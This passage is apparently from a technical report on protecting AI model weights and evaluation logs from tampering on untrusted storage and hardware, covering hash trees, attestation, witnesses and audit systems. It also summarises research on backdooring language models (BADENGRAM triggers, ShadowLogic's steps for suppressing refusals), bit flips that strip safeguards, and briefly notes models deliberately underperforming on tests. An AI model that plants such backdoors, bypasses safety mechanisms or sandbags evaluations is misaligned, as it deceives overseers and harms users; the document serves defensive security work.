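An attacker with a stolen key can forge attestation reports without breaking the hash tree, and the client then has no evidence that a machine is using the tree. One stolen key is enough for any number of servers, because the report doesn't have to come from the machine that held the key. The same forgery would work against a system that hashes weights at startup.

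An operator's own check of a suspect drive still works even if an attacker has stolen keys elsewhere. The theft harms people who rely on a report about a machine they don't control.

The manufacturer can revoke a stolen key once it knows about the theft. After TEE.fail set up a program that produced fake reports, Intel updated its revocation lists and told verifiers to download them again. A verifier with an older saved list would still accept the fake reports. If a thief kept quiet, the stolen key might never be added to the list.

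A client can also receive a genuine report from the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker could divert a connection so that the client verified a legitimate server but sent its data to a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The affected systems included Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

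One remedy is to accept reports only from specific processors in known, secure places. Chuang and colleagues say that several projects are adopting lists of approved processors or checking the hardware's location. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation endorse its own machines, on the grounds that guarded data centres are better protected against interposers. These measures make a key stolen from an unknown machine useless, but they bring the data-centre operator back into the trusted computing base.

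### What each arrangement has to trust

| Arrangement | Does the drive's firmware have to be trusted for the weights' integrity? | What else is in the TCB |
|---|---|---|
| Attested drive, no check by the host | Yes | the controller chip, its manufacturer's keys and reference values, the path to the host, and the host |
| dm-verity on the operator's own machine, without remote attestation | No | the processor, memory, IOMMU and kernel, and the source of the root hash |
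| Modelwrap | No | the processor, GPU and their security firmware, the makers' keys, the measured software, the client's reference values, and the site's physical security |
| Weights hashed in an enclave at startup | No, if the model runs from the copy that the enclave hashed | the same as for Modelwrap, with the hashing program in place of dm-verity |
| Release gate alone | Yes, for every read after the gate | the gate, the people who signed the claims, and every machine that handles the model afterwards |

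## How can evaluation logs be protected on storage that may lie?

The host can hash each log entry before the drive receives it and regularly send the latest hash to another machine. If the drive later alters or loses an entry that the hash covers, anyone who holds the hash can detect the change. They can't use the hash to recover the entry or to tell whether it was accurate when the host wrote it.

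Logs are harder to protect than finished weights because their contents aren't known until the test has run, so nobody can publish a reference hash beforehand. Entries arrive for hours or days, and a missing entry can matter as much as an altered one. If a model gives one dangerous answer in 500 tests, deleting that entry makes the evaluation look clean, even though the other 499 entries are genuine. The developer may be a suspect as well as the drive, because they might prefer a log with fewer failures.

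### Chaining the entries

The simplest protection is a hash chain, in which each hash also covers the one before it. If Eᵢ is entry i and H is SHA-256:

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ Eᵢ)

In a log of eight entries, changing entry 3 changes c₃ through c₈. Removing entry 3 or swapping it with entry 4 also changes c₈, so this one 32-byte value represents the whole log.

The chain uses no secret, so the drive's firmware can alter entry 3 and recompute c₃ to c₈, much as it can rebuild the checksums in ZFS. The firmware can also delete entries 7 and 8, which leaves a valid chain ending at c₆. The chain therefore protects the log only if the host keeps c₈ somewhere the drive can't change it.

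### Erasing keys as the log advances

If the host adds a MAC to each entry, a drive without the key can't forge entries. But an intruder who takes over the host gets the key and can rewrite the whole log. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, limit this damage by changing the key after every entry. They also published a journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). In simplified form, the method works like this:

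1. The host shares a starting key, A₁, with a trusted machine elsewhere.
2. For entry j, the host extends the hash chain and computes a MAC of the new chain value with key Aⱼ.
3. The host computes the next key, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and erases Aⱼ.

An intruder who arrives after entry 8 finds only A₉. They can't reverse the hash to get the earlier keys, so they can't forge entries 1 to 8, a property called forward security. The trusted machine can compute every key from A₁ and check the whole log. The intruder can still write anything from entry 9 onwards.

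The host also encrypts each entry with a key derived from Aⱼ and the entry's type. The trusted machine can then, for example, give a reviewer the keys for scores but not those for confidential prompts. Encryption makes it harder for a drive's firmware to find the entries for failed tests and delete only those.

An attacker can still cut off the end of the log undetected, because the remaining entries match their tags. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) describes this as a threat to any system that stores unencrypted tags with readable logs. In Schneier and Kelsey's method, the host writes a closing entry and then erases the last key. A later intruder can't create a valid closing entry at an earlier point, so a shortened log lacks one. However, a log interrupted by a crash also lacks a closing entry.

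Some later designs merge the tags into one running tag and discard the individual ones, so an attacker who removes the last entries has no valid tag for the rest. *Accountability of Things* (2023) reviews several designs that resist truncation. One of them needs extra storage on the trusted machine for every entry, requires a lot of computation to verify and doesn't allow checks of individual entries. A running tag still fails against a hostile drive if the host stores it there, because the firmware may have kept an earlier tag that matches the shortened log.

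Erasing keys has the same weakness. Schneier and Kelsey assume that the host can permanently delete a key from its short-term memory. But journald, the logging system in most modern Linux distributions, keeps its sealing key in the same directory as the logs, according to Packt's *Sealing journald log files for security*. Poettering explains in *Tempering the Logging Data when Knowing the Verification Key / Time Synchronization* that journald derives new keys as time passes and securely deletes the old ones. A flash drive's firmware can keep the page holding an old key after the host deletes it, then use that key to forge entries. A host that keeps the key only in memory avoids this, but has to start a new log with a new key after each restart.

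In *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald*, Dörre and Ottenhues trace several vulnerabilities in journald itself to a gap between the cryptography's assumptions and the way journald uses it. According to an earlier version, *Secure Logging in between Theory and Practice* (2023), one flaw let an attacker forge past entries without being detected by the validation tool. Launchpad's *CVE 2023-31438* records a disputed claim that an attacker can shorten a sealed log and resume sealing without an error.

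### Short proofs from a tree

An auditor who checks one entry against the latest value of a hash chain has to process everything logged after that entry. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) uses a hash tree that can grow. In a log of 80 million entries, the proof for a randomly chosen entry might take 800 megabytes with a chain, but took about 3 kilobytes with the tree. Most evaluations are far smaller. The hashes of 10,000 entries take up only 320 kilobytes, so a chain is good enough for a single test run. A tree is more useful when many evaluations share one log.

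Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, specify almost the same tree for public logs of website certificates, and note that the mechanism could log any kind of data. For eight entries, the tree looks like this, where N(1–4) is the hash that covers entries 1 to 4:

| Level | Values |
|---|---|
| Entries | E₁ to E₈ |
| Entry hashes | h₁ to h₈, where hᵢ = H(0 ‖ Eᵢ) |
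| Pairs | N(1–2), N(3–4), N(5–6), N(7–8) |
| Halves | N(1–4), N(5–8) |
| Root | R₈ = H(1 ‖ N(1–4) ‖ N(5–8)) |

The 0 or 1 at the start of each input prevents anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a log entry.

Suppose an auditor has R₈ and wants to check that entry 3 is in the log. The log's operator sends the entry and three hashes: h₄, N(1–2) and N(5–8). The auditor then works up the tree:

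1. h₃ = H(0 ‖ E₃)
2. N(3–4) = H(1 ‖ h₃ ‖ h₄)
3. N(1–4) = H(1 ‖ N(1–2) ‖ N(3–4))
4. R₈ = H(1 ‖ N(1–4) ‖ N(5–8))

If the last result matches the auditor's copy of R₈, the three hashes form an inclusion proof that entry 3 is in the log at that position.

A consistency proof shows that a longer log extends a shorter one. Suppose the auditor saved R₄ when the log had four entries. R₄ equals N(1–4), so the operator needs to send only N(5–8). The auditor computes H(1 ‖ R₄ ‖ N(5–8)) and compares it with R₈. If someone changed entry 3 after the auditor saved R₄, they would have to break the hash function to find a value for N(5–8) that makes the check pass.

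Proving that an eight-entry log extends an earlier six-entry version takes three hashes: N(5–6), N(7–8) and N(1–4). The proof grows slowly with the log, needing at most 21 hashes for a million entries.

Crosby and Wallach's tree can also prove that a list of failures is complete. Suppose entries 2 and 7 record failed tests. The host flags them, and every hash above them in the tree gets the flag too. The operator reveals both entries, along with h₁, N(3–4), N(5–6) and h₈, none of which has a flag. Because the hashes also cover the flags, the auditor knows that the operator hasn't left out any flagged entry. But this only proves the list of failures is complete if the host flags each failure correctly when it writes the entry.

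### If the drive drops the last two entries

Suppose the drive loses or deletes entries 7 and 8, and the machine then restarts. The drive returns the first six entries with R₆, which the host signed when the log had six entries. Whether anyone notices depends on which root had already left the machine:

| Latest root held elsewhere | Check on the six-entry log | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | the entries match R₆ and its signature | nobody notices |
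| R₄ | N(5–6) proves that R₆ extends R₄ | nobody notices |
| R₆ | the roots match | nobody notices |
| R₈ | six entries can't produce R₈ | the auditor detects the loss, but can't recover the entries |

In the first three cases, the host would probably resume at entry 7 and give the model the same two prompts again. Models often answer the same prompt differently, so losing the entries for two failed tests could give the model a second chance to pass them.

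A witness is an outside party that keeps signed roots. Whenever it receives a new root, it requests a consistency proof between that root and the previous one. It doesn't need the log entries, so a small server at an auditor, a regulator or another company is enough. A trusted counter in the host could also detect a rollback by the drive, but it wouldn't reassure someone who distrusts the host's owner.

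Crosby and Wallach point out that if a log's operator knows nobody will check a particular root, the operator can tamper with the entries that root covers. Their design requires that clients pass each root to auditors immediately and that at least one auditor be honest.

An operator who controls the signing key could also keep two logs and show R₈ to a regulator and R₈′ to a customer. Each log would pass its own inclusion and consistency checks. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this problem, so they treat each log as a trusted third party. If witnesses exchange the roots they receive, they will catch the operator when they find two different signed roots for the same log at the same size.

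Machines can also act as witnesses for one another. In a variation by Schneier and Kelsey, two machines each record the other's latest chain value in its own log. If the machines in a GPU cluster did this, an attacker who wanted to rewrite one machine's log would have to rewrite many others too.

### How often to send a root

The drive can remove only entries that no outside root covers yet. If the log grows by r entries per second, the host sends a root every T seconds, and the root takes d seconds to arrive, the largest number at risk is:

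r × (T + d)

With two entries per second and a one-second delay, sending a root every ten minutes leaves up to 1,202 entries at risk. Sending one every ten seconds reduces this to 22. The host can also wait for the witness's signed receipt after each entry, which leaves only the current entry at risk. Schneier and Kelsey describe the interval as a "knob" that designers can adjust according to how often they expect attackers to succeed.

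Computing roots frequently takes little processor time. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 entries per second on one processor core, including signatures, much faster than most large models answer prompts. Waiting for receipts can take longer. If each receipt took 0.1 seconds, testing 10,000 prompts one after another would take about 17 minutes longer, though the delay would be shorter if the host tested several prompts at once.

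A short interval between roots limits how many entries the drive can remove, but not how important they are. Firmware that can read the entries could wait for a dangerous answer and make the drive fail before the host sends the next root. The host can make this easier to notice by sending the witness the list of planned prompts, or its hash, before the test starts, so that a log that stops at entry 6 of 8 is clearly unfinished.

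Before an evaluation program resumes an interrupted run, it should check the existing log against both the run's plan and the latest root held by the witness. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) describes a research program that resumes only if the log matches the beginning of a fixed plan. This catches entries that are out of order or don't belong, but it doesn't catch entries missing from the end, because a log that has lost its last two entries still matches the beginning of the plan.

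### Writing an entry

Taking the host's steps in this order avoids relying on the drive:

1. The host receives the model's answer and builds the complete entry in memory.
2. It hashes the entry, updates the tree and signs the new root.
3. It sends the root to the witness and a copy of the entry to another machine.
4. It writes the entry to the drive.

If the host hashes the log by reading the file back after the test, it may sign a version that the drive has already changed. The program in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* does better by recording hashes of the request and raw response around each call to the model. It also creates a final manifest with a hash of every file, but it would have to keep a copy of the manifest elsewhere to protect against a hostile drive.

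If the server running the model signs each answer before sending it, neither the evaluation machine nor its storage can change the answer unnoticed. This would help an auditor who tests a model over the internet, if the auditor trusts the server's key.

A drive can report that it has saved a log entry without keeping it, as with the lost writes described earlier. Even if the entry can be read back, the drive may discard it later.

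Schneier and Kelsey stress that cryptography can detect deletion but can't prevent it. They suggest write-once disks or a paper printout, and say that a host with a fast, reliable connection to a trusted machine can send every entry there. Evaluation logs are small enough for this. At 20 kilobytes each, 10,000 entries take up 200 megabytes, compared with 140 gigabytes for the weights in the earlier examples. If the two copies differ, the root shows which one is correct.

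A crash between steps 3 and 4 can leave R₈ at the witness and only six entries on the drive. The operator can restore the missing entries from the second copy. If that copy is missing too, the operator should start a new log whose first entry cites R₈, so readers can see the gap.

### What the log has to include

A perfectly preserved list of scores is of little use if someone can attach it to a different model. One log therefore has to tie together the model, the test and the results:

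| Item | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Hash of the weights, tokenizer and model configuration | a developer presents another model's scores as this model's |
| Full prompts and a hash of the test set | someone replaces the difficult questions |
| Settings, such as temperature, output limits, available tools and software versions | a reader can't tell under what conditions the model passed |
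| Raw outputs, tool calls, errors and retries | a tester repeats a question until the model passes |
| Scorer, including any judge model and its instructions | someone applies a more lenient standard |
| Individual scores and the formula for the total | a report gives a total that the outputs don't support |
| Run number, planned prompts and closing entry | someone leaves out the end of the test |

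The host can put items that stay the same, such as the model hash, in the first entry, since every later root covers it. If the host signed these items separately, someone could pair a genuine model hash with genuine scores from another test.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a similar record for AI systems that assess grant applications. An enclave signs a bundle that links the approved model, scoring rubric and prompt to the application and the output. The bundle then goes into an append-only hash tree with consistency proofs. Anyone with the bundle and the reference manifest can check that the approved model and rubric were in use and that nobody changed the output afterwards.

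*MemStrata* (2026), which reports tests of a memory system for language models, recommends that outside testers publish every request and response, the judge's configuration and all failures. Readers can then rescore the outputs themselves. However, this also exposes the test questions, so future developers can train on them. Evaluators who want to reuse a test may therefore prefer to publish only the root and give the entries to auditors.

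### KNOX and unfinished runs

Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, present a system that lets regulators check how AI agents behaved in a test. The agent runs in a confidential virtual machine on an Intel processor, with the models on an NVIDIA H100 GPU. KNOX records each tool call, the checks on it and the result as numbered entries in a hash chain:

mᵢ = H(entry i)

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ mᵢ)

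When several agents work in parallel, the record branches. KNOX therefore computes a second hash, s, over the shape of the record, including which entry each branch came from. At the end of a run with N entries, the hardware signs a summary containing c_N and s. A verifier can recompute both values from the record and reach one of these conclusions:

| What the verifier finds | Conclusion |
|---|---|
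| The hashes are consistent and match the signed summary | a complete run |
| The hashes are consistent, but there is no valid hardware signature | an unfinished run, acceptable only as a prefix |
| A hash doesn't match, a number is missing or a link is broken | tampering |

If a drive deletes the last entries and the signed summary, the run looks unfinished. A verifier shouldn't rely on results from an unfinished run because, as Duddu and colleagues note, anyone can compute consistent hashes for a forged record.

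KNOX also keeps the current run in memory, so a crash or forced shutdown discards everything, including partial attestations. An operator who controls the power could therefore stop a run that was going badly without leaving a trace. Registering the run with a witness beforehand would at least show that it had started.

Signing intermediate summaries would preserve more. One hardware signature takes about 4 milliseconds, so signing after each of 10,000 entries would add about 40 seconds. In the reported tests, which used one hardware signature per run, KNOX added less than 1% to the running time, not counting the enclave's overhead. The tests covered KNOX's speed and its checks on agents' actions. The claim that it detects altered records is instead supported by a security argument, which excludes physical attacks. An attacker with a stolen attestation key could sign a summary of a run that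 never happened.

### Attestable Audits

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) use an enclave so that a developer and an auditor can run a test without showing each other the weights or the questions. Both send encrypted files to the enclave, which runs the audit and produces a single overall result. The enclave signs a statement linking that result to hashes of the model, the audit code and the test data, and publishes it in a transparency log. Users can later check that the model answering them has the same hash as the one that passed.

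This greatly reduces what storage has to preserve, since the enclave has no permanent storage and publishes only a short statement. But outsiders see only the overall result, so they can't re-score individual answers. An auditor investigating an unexpected result would need a more detailed log, which the enclave could encrypt and add to the same tree.

The prototype ran Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on ordinary processors, using 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a GPU without an enclave. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a similar processor without one and $0.12 on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs that support enclaves to reduce the overhead to as little as fivefold.

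Fitting the model into memory required compressing its weights to 4 bits each. The system can prove that the compressed model came from the original, so a developer could audit the small version and deploy the large one. But the compressed model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the 16-bit model on the GPU. Some of this gap came from a difference in context size, but the gap is still a good reason to audit the exact version that users will get.

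### True entries and missing runs

An intact log shows that nobody changed the entries after the host committed to them, but not that the entries were true when the host wrote them. Kelsey, quoted in Travis H.'s *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), warned that cryptographic logs "only work if the logging machine is honest" when it writes the entries. A compromised host can invent an answer, hash it correctly and send a valid root to every witness. The scores can also be misleading when the log is accurate, because a model may deliberately perform badly in a test.

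*MemStrata* similarly warns that its own hashes and signatures can't stop a dishonest tester from inventing a run, using known answers or selecting favourable results. For example, if a model passes a safety test only one time in ten, a developer who runs the test 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one pass, and can publish only the log of that run, with every entry intact.

Registering each run with a witness before it starts exposes any registered runs that the developer later leaves out. Schneier and Kelsey's method does something similar by giving the trusted machine the starting key before the log begins, so an attacker can't later delete the whole log and claim it never existed. But a developer can still do practice runs on another machine without registering them.

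Keeping the questions secret makes such practice much harder. In Attestable Audits, the developer never sees the test data unencrypted, and the auditor has to supply it to a fresh enclave for each audit and so can count the runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) said that results developers report without verification provide very little confidence. It estimated that using enclaves to prove that the tested and deployed models were the same was one to four years away.

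## Which threats to a frontier model's weights remain after every block is verified?

Checking every block shows only that the host received the bytes someone approved. An attacker may have altered the model before the approved hash was computed, or altered a file that the manifest leaves out. Weights can also change in memory after the check. The drive can lose data or stop returning it, and an attacker who controls the drive may be able to copy the weights without changing them.

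### Poisoning before the hash

If someone alters the weights before the developer computes the root hash, every server will accept the altered version and reject the original. The change can be very small. In *BADENGRAM*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) retrained only 0.019% of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters. About 51 billion of these parameters form a table in which the model looks up stored values for short sequences of input tokens. The researchers retrained the six tensors (arrays of weights) that control how the looked-up values affect the rest of the computation, which together have 32.8 million parameters.

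The altered model refuses most harmful requests until a prompt contains a particular meaningless string, the trigger. The researchers trained one altered version for each of two sets of harmful requests and measured how often the model complied:

| Model | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Original, with trigger | 3.5% | 0.0% |
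| Altered, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Altered, with trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

Without the trigger, the poisoned model complied with about one of the 115 HarmBench requests and the original with about two, so a safety test that doesn't include the trigger would make the poisoned model look slightly safer. On 100 ordinary factual questions, the AdvBench version scored 84% and the original 87%, a gap that few testers would take as a sign of tampering.

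Fogel and colleagues also wrote a program that checks a model's files against a signed manifest before loading. It accepted the original model. After the researchers installed their changes, it rejected the model and flagged exactly the six altered tensors. Because the model was signed before it was changed, the test is good evidence that signing works against tampering during distribution. The researchers say that their program can't detect a model that was already malicious when the developer signed it, or a compromise of the systems that build and sign models, so signing doesn't help against an intruder inside the developer's own systems. The program also misses changes made after the check.

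People often convert a released model to another file format or compress its weights to fewer bits. This changes the files, so the developer's signature and hashes no longer apply, and whoever did the conversion has to publish new ones. Fogel and colleagues name a compromised build system that republishes converted files as one route for their attack. A customer who downloads a converted copy has to trust whoever converted it, even if the copy's signature is valid. If the conversion is repeatable, someone else can check it by running the same program on the verified original and comparing the hashes.

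Repeating a frontier training run to check its result would cost far too much, and small differences in the order of calculations would probably produce different weights anyway. The developer can start from the hash it computed before first saving the weights. For each later step, such as compression, it can sign a record of the input hash, the program that ran and the output hash. An attacker would then have to interfere with a recorded step, where someone might find the change, or with the training itself. Hashes can't reveal a backdoor that the model learned from poisoned training data.

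The lookup table doesn't have to sit in GPU memory, because the software can work out in advance which entries it will need and fetch only those from host memory or cheaper storage. If the entries come from a drive while the model is running, the host has to verify every read, as dm-verity does. Fogel and colleagues warn that operators may keep separately packaged tables in cloud storage set up for frequent updates, with weaker access controls than the main weights have.

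### Files outside the manifest

Some file formats store a model as a computation graph, which lists the operations to perform and the order in which to perform them. Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025), in *ShadowLogic*, put a backdoor into the graphs of two small language models, Phi-3 mini and Llama 3.2 3B, using a common format called ONNX:

1. They ran 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts through each model and recorded the internal values at every layer.
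2. They found the layer where the average for harmless prompts, b, differed most from the average for harmful ones, h. From these they computed a direction associated with complying instead of refusing, v = α(b − h) / ‖b − h‖, where α sets its strength.
3. They added operations to the graph that look for a trigger phrase and, if they find it, use v to suppress refusals.

The original weights stayed the same, but the backdoor raised compliance with AdvBench's harmful requests from 0% to 62% for Phi-3 and 70% for Llama. Answers took about 1.2% longer, which an operator would be unlikely to notice.

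A checksum over the weights alone would miss this attack, but the graph is stored in a file too, so hashing every file in the model's folder would detect the added operations. Schulz and colleagues, who say that traditional model checksums are ineffective against the attack, recommend hashing or signing the full graph. They also suggest a public registry of graph hashes for trusted releases, which would help customers whose copy came without a signature.

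An attacker can also change a model's answers by altering its wrapper, the program that builds the prompt, passes it to the model and processes the answer before the user sees it. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) altered a wrapper and its settings file without touching the model. The altered wrapper computes a MAC of a hidden marker in its own text and a hash of the whole text, and changes the answer if both match values in the settings file. Splitting the condition between two files makes it harder to find by inspecting either one.

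The researchers tested 15 models with harmless changes, such as adding a banner to each answer. On the five models in their main comparison, the attack succeeded 91 to 100% of the time without defences. When signatures covered the model but not the wrapper and settings, it still succeeded 75 to 82% of the time. It is unclear why partial signing had any effect, since the signatures didn't cover the altered files. Signatures that also cover the wrapper and settings block the attack by design.

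This version of the attack needs a secret key on the machine that runs the wrapper, so someone who only published the altered files apparently couldn't trigger it. A simpler wrapper could change answers without a key, though it would be easier to detect. Ordinary benchmarks are unlikely to reveal either wrapper. In the researchers' tests, accuracy on classification and multiple-choice questions changed by less than two percentage points, because the output still contained the model's answer alongside the added text.

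A complete manifest therefore has to cover everything that can change the output:

| What to list | What an attacker could do if it were missing |
|---|---|
| Every weight file, including add-on adapters and separately stored tables | put a backdoor in the part that nobody hashes |
| The computation graph or model code | add operations that respond to a trigger |
| The tokenizer and the template that formats conversations | insert hidden instructions into every prompt |
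| Settings for the model and for generating text | load a different component or change how the model picks its words |
| The wrapper, including any safety filters | rewrite answers or remove a filter |
| The software and GPU libraries that run the model | compute something else from genuine weights |
| The model's name and version | combine genuine files from different releases |

The check should also reject files that aren't on the list, as Fogel and colleagues' program does, because some loading software automatically reads extra files.

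One organisation rarely controls all these items. The developer can sign the weights, graph, tokenizer and default settings, which are usually in one folder. The operator configures the wrapper and may update it weekly. The operator can sign a second manifest that contains hashes of the developer's manifest and of its own files. The operator can then change the wrapper without a new signature from the developer, and an attacker can't pair the approved wrapper with a different model.

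### Bit flips after loading

Memory chips store bits as electric charge in rows of cells. If a program accesses one row often enough in a short time, charge can leak from cells in a neighbouring row and flip bits there. This effect is called Rowhammer. An attacker can use it to change data they have no permission to write, as long as they can run a program that uses the same memory chips.

Researchers first demonstrated Rowhammer on ordinary computer memory more than a decade ago. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced it on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with GDDR6 memory. With error correction off, they flipped eight bits across the four sections of memory they tested. A single flip was enough to reduce the accuracy of image-recognition models by 56% to 80%.

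One flipped bit can do so much damage because a weight stored as a 16-bit floating-point number has a five-bit exponent. Changing the exponent's highest bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a small weight by 2¹⁶, so 0.01 becomes about 655, which can swamp everything else the layer computes.

The number of possible flips rose sharply within about a year. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, tested four workstation GPUs with error correction off:

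| Attack and GPU | Flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|
| GPUHammer, RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GPUThor, RTX A4000 | 72,768 |
| GPUThor, RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor, RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor, RTX A5000 | 377,552 |

At the highest rate, an attacker could flip about one bit in every 21,000.

NVIDIA had mainly recommended error correction as a defence. On these GPUs, it appears to protect data in groups of 16 bytes, repairing one wrong bit in a group and detecting two. If three bits are wrong, it may change a correct bit and pass on the damaged data without a warning. Across the four GPUs, the GPUThor team found 387 groups with two flipped bits and two groups with three.

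They then turned error correction on for the A6000 and could still cause errors that stopped the GPU. The paper gives an average of one an hour, while CyberInsider, a security news site, reports one every two hours. Even when the GPU detected an error, programs could keep using the damaged data for about 10 milliseconds before the GPU stopped. The researchers used such errors to gain administrator control of the computer, which would let an attacker change the weights directly.

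#### How few flips a language model can tolerate

Language models can keep working after many random bit flips. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model. Each trial flipped 0.03% of the eligible weight bits at random, probably around 200,000 bits, and only 26 trials ended in a catastrophic loss of quality. But the researchers traced some of these failures to a single bit, and an attacker can search for such bits in advance.

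An attacker who chooses which bits to flip can ruin a model's performance with very few flips. According to *BitFlipScope* (2025), an attack called GenBFA cut the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 67.3% to 0% with three flips. *SBFA* (2025) reports that a single flip pushed Qwen, Llama and Gemma models below random guessing on two standard tests. The altered weight stayed within the normal range for its layer, so a scan for extreme values would miss it.

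Operators might not notice that a model had lost its safeguards if it still wrote fluently, though they would probably notice if it stopped working. *TFL* (2026) cites an attack called PrisonBreak that bypassed language models' safety mechanisms with fewer than 25 bit flips.

An attacker who uses Rowhammer can flip only certain bits, and has to get the right part of the model into a vulnerable part of the memory. A result that assumes a free choice of bits therefore overstates what the attacker can do today. GPUThor makes the attack easier by providing thousands of times as many vulnerable bits to choose from.

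It is also unclear how far these results apply to the data-centre GPUs that run frontier models, which generally use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead of GDDR6. According to CyberInsider, NVIDIA says that the GPUThor access patterns caused no flips on the HBM2e devices tested. This is only mildly reassuring, because the researchers designed those patterns for GDDR6. *GPUHammer* cites laboratory tests in which an older type, HBM2, was vulnerable after about 20,000 accesses to a row.

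#### Defences against flips

In August, OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for research, passed on NVIDIA's updated advice. NVIDIA recommends that operators combine error correction with IOMMU protection, watch for memory errors and unexpected GPU resets, and review who shares each GPU. Neither error correction alone nor a driver update is a complete defence.

NVIDIA says a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit an attacker who controls the GPU from taking control of the host. Security Affairs' *GPUBreach exploit uses GPU memory bit-flips to achieve full system takeover* describes an earlier attack that went from the GPU to the host with the IOMMU on, so an operator shouldn't rely on the IOMMU alone.

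A frontier developer's best protection is probably to avoid sharing GPUs. These attacks only work if the attacker can run their own program on the GPU, so if the developer allows only its own software there, an outsider has to break in first.

The operator can also periodically rehash the weights in GPU memory, using a method like Sentry's, and reload them from a verified copy if the hash has changed. Any answers the model gave since the last successful check would be in doubt. Hashing the weights also misses changes to other data in GPU memory. The GPUBreach researchers, quoted by Security Affairs, cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0% by altering one instruction in an NVIDIA mathematics library, a change that would have left the hash of the weights the same.

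### Lost data and drives that refuse to answer

A customer can usually download a damaged weight file again, but a developer that loses its only copy of an unreleased model would have to train it again, so it needs its own redundant storage.

The simplest form of redundancy is a complete copy on another drive. Erasure coding uses less space. The host could split a 140-gigabyte file into ten pieces of 14 gigabytes, compute four more pieces of the same size from them, and put each of the 14 pieces on a different drive. Any ten pieces are enough to rebuild the file.

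| Method | Total storage | Drives that can fail without loss |
|---|---|---|
| Two complete copies | 280 GB | 1 |
| Three complete copies | 420 GB | 2 |
| Ten pieces plus four extra | 196 GB | 4 |

The last figure assumes that the host knows which pieces are bad. A drive that returns altered data is harder to identify than a dead one. In general, a code that turns k pieces into n can replace n − k missing pieces, but can correct only half as many wrong ones if their positions are unknown. In this example, the limit falls from four to two. If a signed manifest lists the hash of each piece, the host can identify the wrong ones and treat them as missing, which restores the limit to four. It should still check the rebuilt file against the root hash.

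Redundancy is also much less effective if the drives fail together. In November 2019, Hewlett Packard Enterprise warned customers that a firmware fault would make some of its solid-state drives fail after exactly 32,768 hours of operation, or about three years and nine months. The data would be unrecoverable without a backup. Drives that entered service on the same day would fail at almost the same time, so an array of them could lose every piece or copy at once. An attacker who installed malicious firmware on all the drives could make them all fail on a chosen date.

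Using drives of different makes reduces this risk, but drives from different brands can contain the same controller and could share a firmware fault. Several brands use the Phison S11, for example. In the 14-piece example, no more than four pieces should be on drives with the same controller and firmware, so the operator needs at least four types of drive.

An offline copy adds protection because an attacker on the network can't send it commands. The operator should occasionally read the whole copy on a separate machine and check it against the root hash. Otherwise, nobody will notice decay until they need the copy. The drive can also carry malicious firmware from before it went into storage, so it makes sense to keep the manifest and any decryption key elsewhere.

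### Copying the weights

Copying a file leaves it unchanged, so integrity checks can't detect theft. A malicious drive can read everything it stores unless the host encrypts the data first. The drive normally has no network connection, so the attacker also needs a way to get the data out.

Zaddach and colleagues showed one way to do this, using comments on a web forum. At the 74 kilobytes per second they reached in an emulated test, extracting 140 gigabytes would take about 22 days. Someone with access to the building, or to drives that leave it for repair or disposal, could get the weights much faster by taking a drive.

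If the host encrypts each block before writing it, the drive stores only data that it can't read. The host decrypts each block after reading it back. A few details determine how much this protects:

- **The key.** The host can get the key from a TPM or a separate key server. As with a MAC key, it has to keep the key out of the drive's reach.
- **Old data.** The host should encrypt the weights from the first write. If an operator turns on encryption later, a flash drive may still hold the earlier, unencrypted blocks.
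- **Access patterns.** The drive can still see how much data it holds, and which blocks the host reads and when.

Encryption also makes disposal easier. If the operator destroys every copy of the key, the weights on an old drive become unreadable, even if its firmware kept blocks that the host deleted.

The protection ends when the host decrypts the weights for use. According to Security Affairs, the GPUBreach researchers showed that their attack on GPU memory can leak a language model's weights.

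### What is public about frontier developers

Most public advice on securing frontier models concerns theft. The best-known example is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND. It identifies 38 types of attack and defines five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should withstand the most capable states. Its recommendations include keeping the weights on fewer systems, giving fewer people access, and using confidential computing to protect the weights while they are in use. The SL5 Task Force, a separate group, has since worked on what SL5 would require.

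Developers' documents have a similar focus. When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it described limits on how fast data can leave its systems and a rule requiring two people to approve access to the weights. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* refers to RAND's levels when it recommends security against theft.

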